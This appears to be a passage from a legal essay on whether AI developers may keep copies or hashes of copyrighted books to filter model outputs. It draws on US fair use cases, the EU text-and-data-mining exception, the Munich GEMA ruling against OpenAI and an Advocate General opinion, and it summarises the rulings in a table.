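The best American precedent for a filter is *A.V. v. iParadigms*, a 2009 appeals court decision about Turnitin, a service that detects plagiarism by comparing students' essays with an archive of earlier ones. Four students sued because it had archived their essays in full. The court held that this was fair use, an exception to copyright that depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Turnitin used the essays for comparison rather than for reading, and it did not compete with them.

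Lawyers call this non-expressive use. In 2015 another appeals court applied similar reasoning to Google, which had scanned millions of library books to make them searchable and showed users only short extracts. A filter has a stronger claim in one respect, because it need not show any of the text. It also protects the owner's market by blocking copies that might replace the book.

But Turnitin got its material from schools, and Google got its material from libraries. Alsup doubted that any company could justify downloading a pirated book that it could have bought, even for a later fair use. Another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, was more willing in *Kadrey v. Meta* to judge a download by its ultimate purpose. A filter built from pirated books would be a poor test of whether filters may keep copyrighted works when lawful copies are available.

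Copyright owners also have reason to distrust a developer who says a library is only for filtering. A clean digital copy of every book is excellent training data, and an outsider cannot easily see whether engineers have trained a model on it. Keeping only hashes of separate blocks of text would largely meet this objection, because nobody can train a useful language model on hashes.

| Question | Ruling | Status |
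|---|---|---|
| May a company archive essays to detect plagiarism? | Yes, under US fair use | Decided on appeal |
| May it scan library books to build a search index? | Yes, under US fair use | Decided on appeal |
| May it scan books it has bought and keep the scans? | Yes, in *Bartz* | Trial court only |
| May it keep a permanent library of pirated books? | No, in *Bartz* | Trial court only |
| Does the EU mining exception cover memorised lyrics? | No, in Munich | Under appeal |
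| May an AI developer keep an index of unlicensed works to filter answers? | No ruling | Inferred from the other cases |

### Text and data mining in the EU

EU law has no general fair use exception. The closest equivalent for companies is an exception for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and correlations. It lets companies copy works they can lawfully access and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. A filter arguably qualifies, because checking whether an answer matches a book is automated analysis that produces information.

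The Munich court's reasons for ruling against OpenAI may support letting a filter keep copyrighted works. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the court accepted that the text and data mining exception covers copying to prepare training data. It refused to extend the exception to memorised lyrics because, as Mondaq explains, they served no continuing purpose of analysis. A filter's index does serve that purpose, because the filter checks each of the model's answers against it.

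Some criticism of the Munich ruling is less helpful to filters. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* says that the external index some chatbots search before answering stores real copies, unlike model weights. By that reasoning, a filter that keeps full text would store real copies too. Okoń objects in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that treating memorisation as infringement undermines the mining exception and favours closed models over open ones. Filters would probably increase that advantage, because a company can filter answers on its own servers but cannot make people who download its model do the same.

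The EU's Court of Justice may soon give some guidance. Szpunar (2026), in the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises it on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He considers the questions about training inadmissible because nothing suggests that Google trained on the publisher's articles, but he gives provisional views on them, including that training involves acts of reproduction. More usefully for filters, he concludes that, depending on the circumstances, the law may restrict or freely permit the technical copies that a chatbot makes when it retrieves news articles.

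Even if the mining exception covers filters, owners can opt out of it. The owners most worried about AI are the most likely to opt out, which would remove the clearest legal basis for building a filter to protect their works. They can avoid this by refusing permission for training while supplying reference files, or just hashes of them, for filtering.
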